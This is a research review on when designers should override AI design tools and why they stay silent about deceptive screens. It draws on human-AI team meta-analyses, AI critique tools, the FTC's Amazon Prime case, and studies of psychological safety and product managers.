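Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked samples of the work themselves. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium-sized gap. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

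Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams in those experiments gained 0.46 over the better partner when the human was the stronger of the two, and lost 0.54 when the AI was. The review also found losses in decision tasks and gains in content creation tasks.

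The meal experiment fits the pattern. People scored 64.6% alone and 67.5% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone scored 77.5%. People with advice would have done better by accepting every suggestion, including the wrong ones.

These reviews do not show that the AI is better than designers at judging whether a screen treats people fairly, so they do not mean that designers should stop overriding it. They pool measures such as speed, accuracy and creative quality. If an experiment scored cancellation pages by how many members stayed, the pause-only page would score well, and a designer who added a cancel button would appear to have made the team's results worse. The reviews do show that adding a person does not automatically improve a decision, so a company should find out which judgements its designers make better than its tools do.

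Some evidence supports the way Zaha Hadid Architects works. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when they did not. They treat this as a hypothesis because they were comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Ramalingam and colleagues concede that human-AI teams were the strongest chess players for only about a decade, after which the humans added little. They expect design to be different because it involves competing values and missing information. That seems right for deciding whether a company should make leaving easy, but less obviously right for judging whether text has enough contrast.

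### AI as a critic

In most of these experiments, the AI supplied the answers. The results were more promising in two experiments from 2026, where the AI raised objections and left the answers to the designers.

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to redesign a city website on which residents report potholes and graffiti. The students came up with ideas and later revised them. In between, a third simply reflected on their work, and another third followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected. For the rest, an AI agent posted blunt objections on their digital whiteboard, each from the point of view of someone the design might hurt.

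| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

The students who reflected alone added ideas but deleted none, though they knew they could. Three students in the agent group deleted four ideas in total. One had planned to give priority to requests from the most active users, until the agent objected that the site could become a popularity contest. Another had proposed a chatbot to settle every question online. After an objection about older people without smartphones, the student changed the proposal so that the chatbot would take down the details and pass the conversation to the city's call centre.

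The written prompts led to nearly as many edits as the agent did, and the difference could be due to chance. A company could therefore get much of the benefit from a page of good questions. But the prompts seemed to discourage new ideas, and one student said that wondering whether people would approve "brought all those ideas down".

No independent evaluator judged whether the revised designs were better. The students were also reconsidering their own ideas, which may be harder to give up than a generated screen, or easier because a sticky note doesn't look finished. The agent's objections came from imagined people, so they could not show how common a concern was.

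*CritiqueCrew* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of professional designers' work. Its tool, also called CritiqueCrew, works inside Figma and criticises a design from the viewpoints of a user-experience designer, a product manager and an engineer. In the first of two studies, 24 designers each had 20 minutes to repair a set of screens in which the researchers had planted about 16 faults. They fixed an average of 7.96 faults with an existing AI checker that lists problems and 9.58 with CritiqueCrew. Three senior designers who did not know which tool had been used also rated the CritiqueCrew designs higher, at 5.22 against 4.30 out of 7. In the second study, 24 other designers fixed an average of 11.08 faults with the three separate viewpoints and 9.92 with one all-purpose AI expert.

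Those numbers are the closest thing here to a direct test of whether designers notice faults. Professionals who knew they were looking for faults, and had an AI pointing some out, still left about a third or more of the faults in place. However, they had only twenty minutes, and a real team would have more than one reviewer.

The tool also raised the designers' trust in AI, from 2.89 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. Trust helps when the critic is right, but a designer who trusts it may assume that a design is fine because the critic raised no objection. Han and Martelaro have the same worry about their students, some of whom felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent. None of the three viewpoints in CritiqueCrew represented the law or a company's ethical guidelines, and the product manager's viewpoint would presumably have favored the pause button.

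### When is an override right?

An override is correct if the human's decision was better than the AI's, so counting correct overrides requires a standard for judging both decisions. The meal experiment has one. In it, 471 of the 2,160 final choices went against the AI's advice. Of those overrides, 128 (27%) were right, and the rest made the answer worse.

The adviser was right more often than the participants were, so most of their disagreements with it would be mistakes even if they weren't unusually stubborn. The accuracy of overrides therefore depends heavily on how often the tool fails at the task. In the shop audit, four in five generated cancellation screens contained a deceptive design, so rejecting all of them without looking would have been right about 80% of the time by the labellers' definitions. Rejecting every search panel the same way would have been wrong 94% of the time.

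*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) shows the same trade-off from the other side. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation, others saw only the evidence behind it, and a third group could pick a possible answer and see the evidence relevant to it.

| What people saw | Went along with the AI when it was wrong | Went against the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 74% | 18% |
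| Evidence only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for an answer they picked | 53% | 24% |

Withholding the recommendation made people more independent, so they rejected more good advice as well as more bad. If these percentages held for any tool, letting people pick an answer and examine the evidence would reduce total mistakes only where the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. A company could reasonably use this approach for cancellation and sign-up screens and skip it for order-tracking pages.

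Ethical judgements mostly can't be scored against a correct answer. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that research on human oversight has concentrated on technical and organisational control and has paid far less attention to moral deliberation. The tendency to defer to the AI, seen in the scored experiments, probably carries over to ethical judgements, because a finished-looking page is no easier to challenge when the question is ethical. It may even be stronger there, because a designer who wrongly accepts a deceptive screen may never learn of the mistake. The 27% figure does not carry over, because it comes from one tool, one task and people without special training.

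Some ethical guidelines can be checked almost objectively. For example, two people who check whether a member can leave from the cancellation page will agree. With a vaguer guideline, such as respecting users' autonomy, the best available test may be whether several people, judging separately, reach the same verdict. The audit's labellers agreed poorly at first and much better after they rewrote the unclear definitions. So when two designers disagree about an override, it may be because the guideline is unclear and needs rewriting, not because one of them is wrong.

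The two kinds of mistake also harm different people to different degrees, though the meal experiment deducted one point for either. If a designer wrongly insists on a cancel button, the company loses some members who might have been content with a pause, whereas if the designer wrongly accepts the page without one, people who wanted to leave keep paying. A company that takes its guidelines seriously should tolerate a fair number of mistaken objections to avoid wrong acceptances, even if its designers' overrides would score badly in a test like the meal experiment.

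## Why do designers who see a problem stay silent or lose the argument?

Designers who see a problem usually lose the argument because the people who decide have sales targets and launch dates to meet, and don't have to answer objections before the design goes out. Other designers stay silent because they could lose a promotion or a job for objecting, because the work may reach them after others have made the important decisions, or because the company may have no rule that would prove them right.

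The evidence comes from interviews and fieldwork inside technology companies and from one large court case. Most of it concerns human-made designs or staff who work only on AI ethics, but a designer who objects to an AI-generated screen faces the same managers and targets.

### Sales targets and launch dates

People who brush aside ethical objections seldom seem to disagree with them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Interviewees described product teams as agreeable, and one said that everyone was happy to take part. But as the launch date approached, another said, the usual reply was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

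Leaders set release dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether a team had time for anything beyond meeting them. Teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, for example after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the release. Reviewers who joined at the idea stage had better experiences.

Targets also made it harder to act on problems. Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, such as monthly users, that they want every team to raise. One interviewee had interned at a company whose business depended on engagement, looking for evidence that linked its platform to real-world harm. To justify slowing anything down, the evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by carrying on. The intern never saw any that did.

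The pause-only cancellation page would produce the same imbalance. Within a week, the product manager can show how many members stayed, while the designer has no data on those who were trying to leave unless someone surveys them.

Speed is only part of the explanation. In *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace*, Gorichanaz (2025) studied 14 American user-experience (UX) professionals whose companies had failed to design around users' needs even with UX staff involved. The study used Q methodology, in which people typically rank a set of statements and the researcher looks for groups of similar rankings. Gorichanaz found five kinds of situation. Three are called "Single-Minded Arrogance", "Moving Fast and Breaking Things" and "Sidestepping Responsibility", and the other two concern rival visions of the product and teams that simply get by. The five differ in how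 fast the company moves and how clear its vision is.

More time would probably help in only some of these situations, because an executive who is certain of being right can ignore an objection even when there is plenty of time. Fourteen people are too few to show how common each situation is.

### Narrow tasks and no say in the decision

Hu (2025) spent three months observing work at a major Chinese e-commerce company, called Market in the thesis *From the “Vacuum Chamber”*, and interviewed 13 UX designers, three product designers and two front-end developers. Hu uses Ursula Franklin's distinction, from *The Real World of Technology*, between holistic work, in which one person controls a job from idea to finished product, as a potter does, and prescriptive work, in which the organisation divides the job into steps and gives each person one of them.

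UX designers learn the first kind at university and encounter the second at work. Market ran its projects in fixed, consecutive stages, and the UX designers' stage came after the main decisions. They turned other people's wireframes into finished screens and had little influence over what the screens were for. Participants called this being a "mockup monkey".

A designer who receives a wireframe of only one cancellation screen may never see a fault in the flow, because they cannot tell whether the next screen has a cancel button. A designer who does notice the fault has to ask colleagues to reopen a stage they consider finished.

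Hu studied a single company, and designers surely have more influence at others. But Gorichanaz reviews earlier research with similar findings. In a 2023 study, Poiroux and colleagues found that designers often discussed ethics, but the discussions seldom led to concrete action. The designers tended to defer to clients, even against their own recommendations.

Staff with "ethics" in their job description have a similar problem. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed could recommend changes but generally could not require them before a launch. A former engineer on such a team said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

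Ali and colleagues attribute this to decoupling, a gap between the principles an organisation states and what its staff do day to day. Staff may ignore a policy, or they may follow it with little effect on the result. The second problem is harder to detect from outside. For example, a company could truthfully announce that it reviews every product for ethical problems, even if the reviewers saw each one only a week before launch and could not delay it.

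Managers can also mistake silence for a sign of good design. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that nobody had ever needed to consult the fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### The risk to the person who objects

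People who cannot require a change have to persuade others to make it, which puts their standing at risk. Companies tend to promote people for meeting launch dates and raising metrics, and an objection threatens both. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said being loud about "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do", because the process did not provide for it.

Another interviewee had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and then left. This person expected to be the one who would spot a problem just before or after a launch and then have to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

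Persuasion also depends on relationships, and reorganisations break them. The intern who was looking for evidence of harm had three bosses in three months. A designer who has spent half a year winning a product manager's trust may have to start again with someone new.

People were cautious about taking part in the study. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. People with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to decline or the most eager to talk, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often companies punish objectors.

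Designers would presumably raise more objections if their team had psychological safety, the shared belief that members can disagree without being punished. They would still need someone who could act on those objections.

### No company rule to point to

People who object often lack the written standard they need. When people interviewed by Ali and colleagues gave engineers tools for checking whether a model treated groups of people fairly, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often nobody could tell them.

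Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*. They held seven focus groups about AI that seems human, such as a chatbot that chats about the weather or expresses feelings. The 30 participants were American technology workers, including UX designers and researchers, product managers, engineers and policy analysts. They could describe many possible harms, but they disagreed about what "humanlike" meant and, without guidance, relied on what they knew from their own jobs.

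Suppose the AI tool adds an assistant to the cancellation page to tell departing members it will miss them. One designer might call this warm, while another might call it emotional pressure. If the company has no rule about such messages, the objection is only one person's taste, and the product manager's taste counts for more.

The paper came out in December 2025, but its focus groups took place in October and November 2023. Many companies have probably written AI guidance since then, though it may not cover questions as specific as this one.

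### Quiet resistance

Staff who cannot win an argument openly sometimes turn to indirect tactics. Wong (2021), in *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work*, interviewed UX professionals at large American technology companies and observed their meetups. The tactics Wong found aimed to make room for UX staff to address social values, make those values visible and relevant to colleagues, and change the company's processes.

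Wong calls this resistance "soft" because the staff tried to change their companies while using the industry's own language and logic. Similarly, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product.

Soft resistance is much safer than confrontation, and Wong argues that it can still lead to real changes. It works best when the ethical choice also makes the product better. An inaccessible form loses customers, so a designer can get it fixed without mentioning principles. But the pause-only page keeps customers, and a designer who has agreed to argue in terms of business results will find that they support keeping the page. A problem relabelled as a quality issue also has to compete with every other quality issue for a place on the roadmap.

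### Amazon Prime: what the staff asked for

The best-documented example of staff losing this argument is Amazon Prime, a paid membership that offers faster delivery, video and other benefits. People, not AI, designed the screens involved.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes many of Amazon's internal emails and memos. The FTC's lawyers chose those documents to win a case, Amazon disputed their account, and no jury ever ruled on it.

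According to the FTC, shoppers were shown a page before checkout with a large orange button, labeled with text such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", that enrolled them in Prime. To decline, they had to click a less conspicuous link, which in one version read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six, across four pages with 15 options. Amazon launched this cancellation process in 2016 and named it Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war. A button labelled "End Membership" only opened the process. The last page placed an option to pause above the two buttons that would end the membership.

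Amazon staff had raised the problem of accidental Prime sign-ups with Prime's leaders since 2016. In 2018 a Prime project tested a clearer page on a small share of American customers, and sign-ups fell. That September, Prime's managers met managers from Shopping Design, a separate organisation that studied customer complaints. The main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose" to prevent unintended ones. Amazon judged Prime largely by its number of subscribers and Shopping Design partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed, so each side argued for its own target. Shopping Design had no authority over the checkout pages, and Prime ended the project.

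Shopping Design then escalated the dispute, which at Amazon means taking it to someone who can break the tie. In June 2019 the executives opened a meeting by reading a memo stating that "customers sign up without knowing they did". Neil Lindsay, who ran Prime, raised what he called the "scary" idea of making it as easy to decline as to join. The FTC alleges that Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, vetoed any change that would reduce enrolment and told Prime to improve the page only "while not hurting signups".

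In 2020 Prime's marketers and researchers tried again, with a memo warning of a "clarity debt". Lindsay agreed to support them, and in September Amazon released three of the changes they wanted. Subscriptions fell, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. In December, according to the FTC, Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the vice president responsible for Prime, decided to undo the changes permanently. A working group formed by a senior researcher asked the company to "urgently revisit" the decision. Ghani wrote to Lindsay in January that the September changes had been near the "minimum bar" of what they wanted to improve, but had hurt the numbers significantly.

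The objectors were blunt. One wrote to Ghani that an unexpected $12.99 charge "could mean grocery money for a family". When a program manager raised the problem in a long email chain, another vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". In a meeting with designers, someone asked Lindsay directly about dark patterns. According to the FTC, Lindsay thought people who had joined unknowingly would see what a great program it was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with the situation.

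### How the case ended

In March 2021 the FTC formally demanded information about both processes. Less than two months later, Amazon's executives decided to change them, under pressure from the FTC and European regulators. Amazon didn't give American customers a shorter way to cancel until 2023.

Amazon settled for $2.5 billion on 25 September 2025, the fourth day of a jury trial. The FTC describes $1 billion of this as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion as refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), Lindsay and Ghani pay nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

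The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order* (2025) also specifies how Amazon must design the sign-up page. The table compares these requirements with the changes that Amazon released and then withdrew in 2020.

| Part of the page | Staff's change, withdrawn in 2020 | Requirement in the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Button to join | Wording that includes "Prime" or "Free Trial" | Wording that refers to Prime membership |
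| Way to decline | A "No thanks" button in place of the link | A clear option or button, with no line about refusing free shipping |
| Price | Visible outside the terms and conditions | Always on the sign-up page, with the automatic renewal |

Amazon's staff had worked out, built and released most of what the court required five years later.

The defendants neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, but a spokesperson told Fortune that "Amazon and our executives have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*). Before the trial, the company argued that some mistakes were inevitable in such a popular programme, and that confusion among a small percentage of customers did not prove a violation (OPB, 2025, *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?*). It also accused the FTC of misinterpreting Amazon's efforts to understand and improve customers' experience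 (Godoy and Catchpole, *Amazon anti-trust trial begins over ‘duping’ Prime members*).

Some of this had support in the evidence. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined by accident, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), issued eight days before the settlement. The three executives testified that they did not believe the screens were deceptive. Customers could also cancel by phone, chat, email or a help page, although the FTC had evidence that very few did. The judge left the jury to decide whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple, but had already ruled that Amazon broke the law by collecting billing details before disclosing all the terms.

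Amazon's complaint about its internal research is partly reasonable, because a company that had never studied accidental sign-ups would have had no embarrassing memos for the FTC to quote. Amazon employed people to find these problems, gave them a database and let them take a dispute to the top of the company. Their failure is therefore more instructive than it would be at a company that ignored its designers.

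### Objections that nobody had to answer

Amazon's staff did nearly everything a designer could be expected to do. They noticed the problem, measured it, tested a better page, wrote memos about customers' trust in business terms, and used the official procedure. Executives read the memos and sometimes agreed. For about three months in 2020, staff even had an override that took effect.

The designers had no power to pause the design. The old page went on enrolling people while the memos circulated, so each postponed decision kept it in use. If the designers had had the authority to stop it, Prime's managers would have had to answer the objection before they could go on using the button.

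The executives also asked themselves, "How many sign-ups are we willing to lose?" That question has no wrong answer, so it invites negotiation, and a team with a subscriber target will always offer a low number. A written standard, such as "nobody joins without knowing it", would at least have made the executives say that they were breaking a rule. Ghani's "minimum bar" could have been that standard, but it was dropped as soon as it became expensive.

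The escalation procedure was weaker than it looked. According to the FTC, Grandinetti had authority over both organisations, and so was responsible for Prime's results as well as for customers' complaints about it. Amazon's side pointed out that Prime did not report directly to Grandinetti until 2021, and the judge left the question of personal liability to the jury. Lawyers argued for years about whether Grandinetti was in charge, so the staff who asked Grandinetti to settle disputes probably could not be sure either.

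Only outsiders could compel Amazon to answer, and a leak helped them. In March 2022 Business Insider published information from current and former employees, and the FTC says it then discovered how much Amazon had failed to hand over. The FTC also alleges that managers had staff label discussions of the problem as legally privileged when they were not. The case may have taught some companies to fix their sign-up pages and others to keep objections out of writing.

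The $2.5 billion settlement was large for the FTC but less so for Amazon. Smith reports that subscriptions brought Amazon more than $44 billion in the previous year, so the settlement equals about three weeks of that revenue.

One lawsuit cannot show how often designers lose these arguments, because when a company takes its designers' advice, there is usually no lawsuit and the memos stay private. Prime was also an unusually valuable product, and a team arguing over a minor settings page might have met less resistance.

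### Does AI weaken designers further?

AI probably weakens designers whose main influence comes from making screens, though the evidence is indirect. None of the studies above measured whether designers who fear for their jobs object less often.

The first reason for worry is job security. The part of design that generators now do most easily is drawing finished screens from somebody else's wireframe, the work of Hu's "mockup monkeys." A designer with only that role is cheap to replace and has good reason to keep quiet. Budd's warning that fewer designers may remain is a forecast, but workers in Díaz and colleagues' focus groups were already describing risks to their own fields in 2023. If Ali and colleagues are right that objecting feels dangerous even to specialists hired to do it, less job security should make it feel more dangerous.

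Faster release removes some of the moments at which people object. Ali and colleagues' interviewees did best when teams consulted them at the idea stage, but a tool that turns an idea into a working prototype in minutes leaves little time for that. Product managers and other non-designers already create most Figma Make files, so there may be no designer present to object. Amazon regularly tested new versions of Prime's sign-up pages, and each clearer version led to fewer sign-ups. This suggests that a company that can generate and test far more versions will find the page that performs best on its target sooner, regardless of how that page affects customers.

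There is also evidence that AI could help. Ali and colleagues found that the standard reply to designers was "We don't have time", which is much less convincing when a designer can build the missing cancel button in an afternoon. A manager who still refuses has to give another reason. AI tools might also undo some of the division of labour that Hu describes, since one designer can now take a screen from first idea to working code, and would then see everything a customer goes through. Most people in the UX Tools survey wanted some human check before shipping AI output, which gives designers a chance to raise problems if companies keep those checks under pressure to release.

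These gains apply mainly to flaws that nobody defends. Amazon's staff had already made and released their better page. AI could have saved them some weeks of work in 2018 and again in 2020, but the executives withdrew the page because it reduced subscriptions. Making it faster would not have changed their decision.

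## What makes designers willing to object and managers willing to act?

Designers are more willing to object when earlier objections have harmed nobody. Managers are more willing to act when the company has committed to a rule and doesn't penalise them for following it. A company has to solve both problems, because a team can talk freely about a bad design and still release it.

Hardly any of the research is about designers questioning AI output. The best evidence on speaking up comes from teams at a furniture manufacturer and from hospital staff, and the best evidence on what makes managers act comes from product managers' accounts of their own work.

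### What psychological safety measures

Research on psychological safety in teams began with Amy Edmondson of Harvard. In an early study of hospital teams, she noticed that nurses in the same hospital expected opposite reactions if they reported a drug error. One said "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", and another said "You get put on trial!"

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) measured such expectations by asking people how accurately seven statements described their team. One was "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Others were about whether members could bring up tough issues, take risks safely, and ask for help easily. A team's score is the average of its members' answers, which makes sense only if they see the team similarly. They largely did, since about 39% of the variation in answers was between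 teams. A company-wide average can therefore hide a team in which nobody dares to object.

The survey covered 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Managers who received each team's work also rated how well the team learned and performed.

Safer teams did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions aloud. Safety accounted for 63% of the differences in learning behaviour when team members described it, but only 35% when outside managers did. The lower figure is probably more trustworthy, because someone who is happy in a team may rate everything about it highly. Teams that learned more also got better ratings for their work. Once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account, safety had no separate link to performance, so it seems to have helped only when it led to learning behaviour.

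One of the safer teams stained furniture parts. Its members had once responded to complaints about drips by looking for mistakes made by whoever complained, but by the time of the study they thanked the person and fixed the drips. In a team that produced brochures, where safety was low, someone said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well."

A friendly team isn't necessarily psychologically safe, because close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. Psychological safety doesn't mean permissiveness either. For a designer with an objection, the seven statements leave two gaps. They don't cover whether anyone acts on a problem after hearing about it, and they are only about the team, not powerful people elsewhere in the company. One product development team at the furniture company avoided questioning its assignment because members feared getting "their hands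 slapped by management". Similarly, a designer might feel safe with the product manager and still be afraid of the vice president who wants fewer cancellations.

Edmondson surveyed one company once, so the study cannot show whether psychological safety made teams learn or whether teams that were doing well came to feel safe. It also could not fully separate psychological safety from trust.

### Does training people to speak up work?

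Hospitals have tested whether training can make staff speak up, since a nurse or junior doctor who stays silent can cost a patient's life. O’Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, reviewed 14 attempts and found mixed results. These five show the range:

- Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthesiologists ways to challenge colleagues and had them practise in simulated operations. They spoke up more afterwards, though less than the researchers expected of people who knew they would get chances to practise it.
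- Raemer and colleagues ran a similar workshop and found no significant change. Only a quarter of the participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthesiologist.
- Thomas and colleagues compared trained staff with a control group in a simulated resuscitation. The trained staff asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more.
- O'Connor and colleagues showed interns videos of senior doctors describing difficult moments from their own time as interns. The interns did not speak up significantly more in exercises with people playing patients.
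- Sayre and colleagues showed nurses videos of senior staff who said that they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses then discussed what held them back and wrote action plans. Their scores for speaking up rose, while a control group's did not.

People can apparently become more willing to speak up without a significant rise in psychological safety. A 2026 review, *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, describes a randomised trial in Switzerland in which 54 operating-room staff trained in simulations and 31 trained with videos. Neither training significantly raised psychological safety, but the simulation group reported more willingness to speak up.

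There is much less evidence that patients benefited. The closest evidence in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review comes from Johnson and Kimsey, who recorded a marked fall in near misses and serious events after a course. They only compared counts from before and after the course, so something else may have caused the fall. Near misses often come to light because staff report them, so a lower count could also mean less reporting.

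Studies of speaking up often don't measure its effects. *Investigating voice in action teams* covers 26 studies from healthcare, aviation and the military. Speaking up was the final outcome measured in 23 of them, and only three looked at its effect on anything else. Training designers to object might therefore lead to more objections, but these studies give a company no good reason to expect fewer deceptive screens.

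Training also puts most of the burden on the person with the least power. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a study in which obstetricians made deliberate errors in front of their teams, criticises earlier simulation research for teaching subordinates to be braver while neglecting what leaders do to keep them quiet. The same criticism would apply to a company that sends designers on an assertiveness course without changing the product manager's targets.

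### Safe teams try AI more, but do they question it?

In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, 56% of whom used AI tools at work. The odds of using AI were about 30% higher for each additional point on a scale of psychological safety. For a typical employee, one more point would mean about a 62% chance of using AI instead of 56%. A full point is a large difference, since scores typically varied by about 0.6 around the average. Among people who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often or for how long they had used it.

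Reich and colleagues describe the effect as meaningful but secondary, a more modest claim than their subtitle, *Psychological Safety as the Key to AI Transformation*. Four of the six authors worked for technology companies (two at Avanade, one at Kyndryl and one at FieldPal.ai). Such companies have a commercial interest in staff adopting AI, and may see reluctance as a fear that managers should remove.

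The study did not measure whether people challenged the tools' output. Staff in a safe team might generate more cancellation pages and question none of them. Some non-users may have been objecting to the tools. The survey would count a designer who avoids a screen generator because it keeps producing cancellation pages that offer only a pause as someone who had not adopted AI.

### A card game about what could go wrong

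In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what people feel free to say when their team discusses AI ethics. They call this freedom a "license to critique", a phrase from research on environmental standards, which found that a written standard makes some criticisms legitimate but implicitly rules out others. Specific ethical guidelines may have the same drawback. A rule about cancelling a membership helps a designer who objects to the pause-only page, but a colleague with a worry that no rule mentions may find it harder to be heard.

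Sixteen people took part, in four groups whose members already knew one another. One company team built AI hardware to observe and help factory workers, another advised its company on ethics, and a third researched algorithms for a media streaming company. The fourth group were activists who campaigned about policing and prison technology.

Each group played the card game *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards such as "blind user" or "locusts" and discuss what might happen. After the sessions, the researchers interviewed 15 of the 16 players separately about how the game compared with their usual discussions.

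The company staff held back at work for several reasons. One woman had been told she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for what she cared about most. Another described large meetings where a new technology drew a stream of thumbs-up emojis, which made it hard to raise a doubt. Colleagues dismissed some concerns as edge cases and could call others "out of scope", which let the team drop them without arguing that they were wrong.

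Several people also said they would not raise certain subjects in front of a manager. But members of the ethics team, who played with their manager present, said they did not censor themselves.

The game got people to speak more openly. When the "random crashes" card came up, one man told his teammates that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told them before, although they also worked on physical machines and often discussed safety.

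The players doubted that this freedom would last once they returned to real projects. One who had done similar exercises said, "The minute you start talking about their projects, you see a very different behavior." People became defensive and stopped imagining what could go wrong. Widder and colleagues concluded that games are unlikely to change products directly. This unflattering conclusion is more believable because one of them, Nikolas Martelaro, helped invent the game.

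They saw more promise in the game as a way to find allies. One player said it had shown "who my allies are in this fight". Two designers who know they share a worry about the cancellation page can raise it together, which is less risky than raising it alone. But the researchers did not follow the teams afterwards, so it is unknown whether any of these allies objected together.

### Product managers who say they do not decide

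Designers and engineers tend to see the product manager as the gatekeeper who decides whether a questionable design ships. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers how they saw this role. They interviewed 25 in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in several countries who worked in or around product management. About half of those surveyed were product managers, and 8% were product designers. Google funded the research.

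The interviewees mostly saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards set by people above them. They thought that senior managers or specialist teams made the ethical decisions. One, whose company had many layers of approval, said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Another said they wanted a promotion but could not get one without shipping something. Smith and colleagues ask who ultimately decides if designers believe that product managers do, and product managers believe that their own bosses do.

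This account partly suits the people giving it, because someone seen as a guardrail gets less blame than someone seen as a gatekeeper. Smith and colleagues warn against using it as a reason to expect less of product managers. Still, it fits the Amazon case, in which senior executives decided to restore the less clear sign-up page. Even if a designer persuades the product manager to add a cancel button, the manager may also need permission.

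The survey asked which of eight responsible practices people had adopted. Smith and colleagues divided the practices into those one person can do without asking and those that need a team, special training or a budget.

| What respondents had done | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% | Cheap |
| Taken training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Costly |
| Asked about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% | Cheap |
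| Built in transparency, such as documentation | 30.7% | Cheap |
| Used methods for explaining a model's output | 30.4% | Costly |
| Tested for bias | 30.0% | Costly |
| Audited AI tools | 25.4% | Costly |
| Tested a system by trying to make it fail | 14.2% | Costly |

Clear incentives were linked to every practice that needs company resources, but had no significant link to two of the three that one person can do alone. A designer can ask what data a model used or where the cancel button is without help, but auditing a tool takes other people's time, so someone senior has to want it done. The rarest practices all need company resources. Training is an exception to this pattern, since it is the second most common practice and is in that group only because a company usually has to provide it.

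### Is it really fourteen times?

The paper's odds ratios ran from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment and from 1.83 to 7.06 for company principles. According to its abstract, the two made some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", but that figure comes from the odds ratio of 14.44 between having a policy on generative AI and testing a system by trying to make it fail.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people without a policy did this kind of testing, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 3.61, or a chance of 78%, which is about four times the original 20%. If only 4% of them did it, the same odds ratio would give about 38%, or about nine times the original chance. The estimate is also very imprecise because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done such testing.

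A survey taken once cannot show that a policy or a leader's commitment caused anything. Worry about AI may lead a company both to write a policy and to test its systems. The analysis accounted for company size and industry, but not for that worry. Each person also reported both the practices and the conditions at work, and someone interested in AI ethics is more likely to know that the company has a policy on it.

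The list of practices did not include objecting to a design or holding one back, although the abstract gives delaying a product as an example of a costly action. Smith and colleagues did ask whether people felt uncomfortable raising issues or feared being called a "troublemaker", but they do not report the answers, which would have been the most useful part of the survey for a company that wants more objections.

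### What leaders can do

When a company's daily practice doesn't match its principles, the gap usually closes because outsiders such as regulators put pressure on the company or because senior managers commit to the principles, according to research reviewed by Smith and colleagues. A speech is a weak form of commitment. One interviewee said management has to tell people "this is how you'll be measured as an employee", because otherwise everyone looks at their growth targets.

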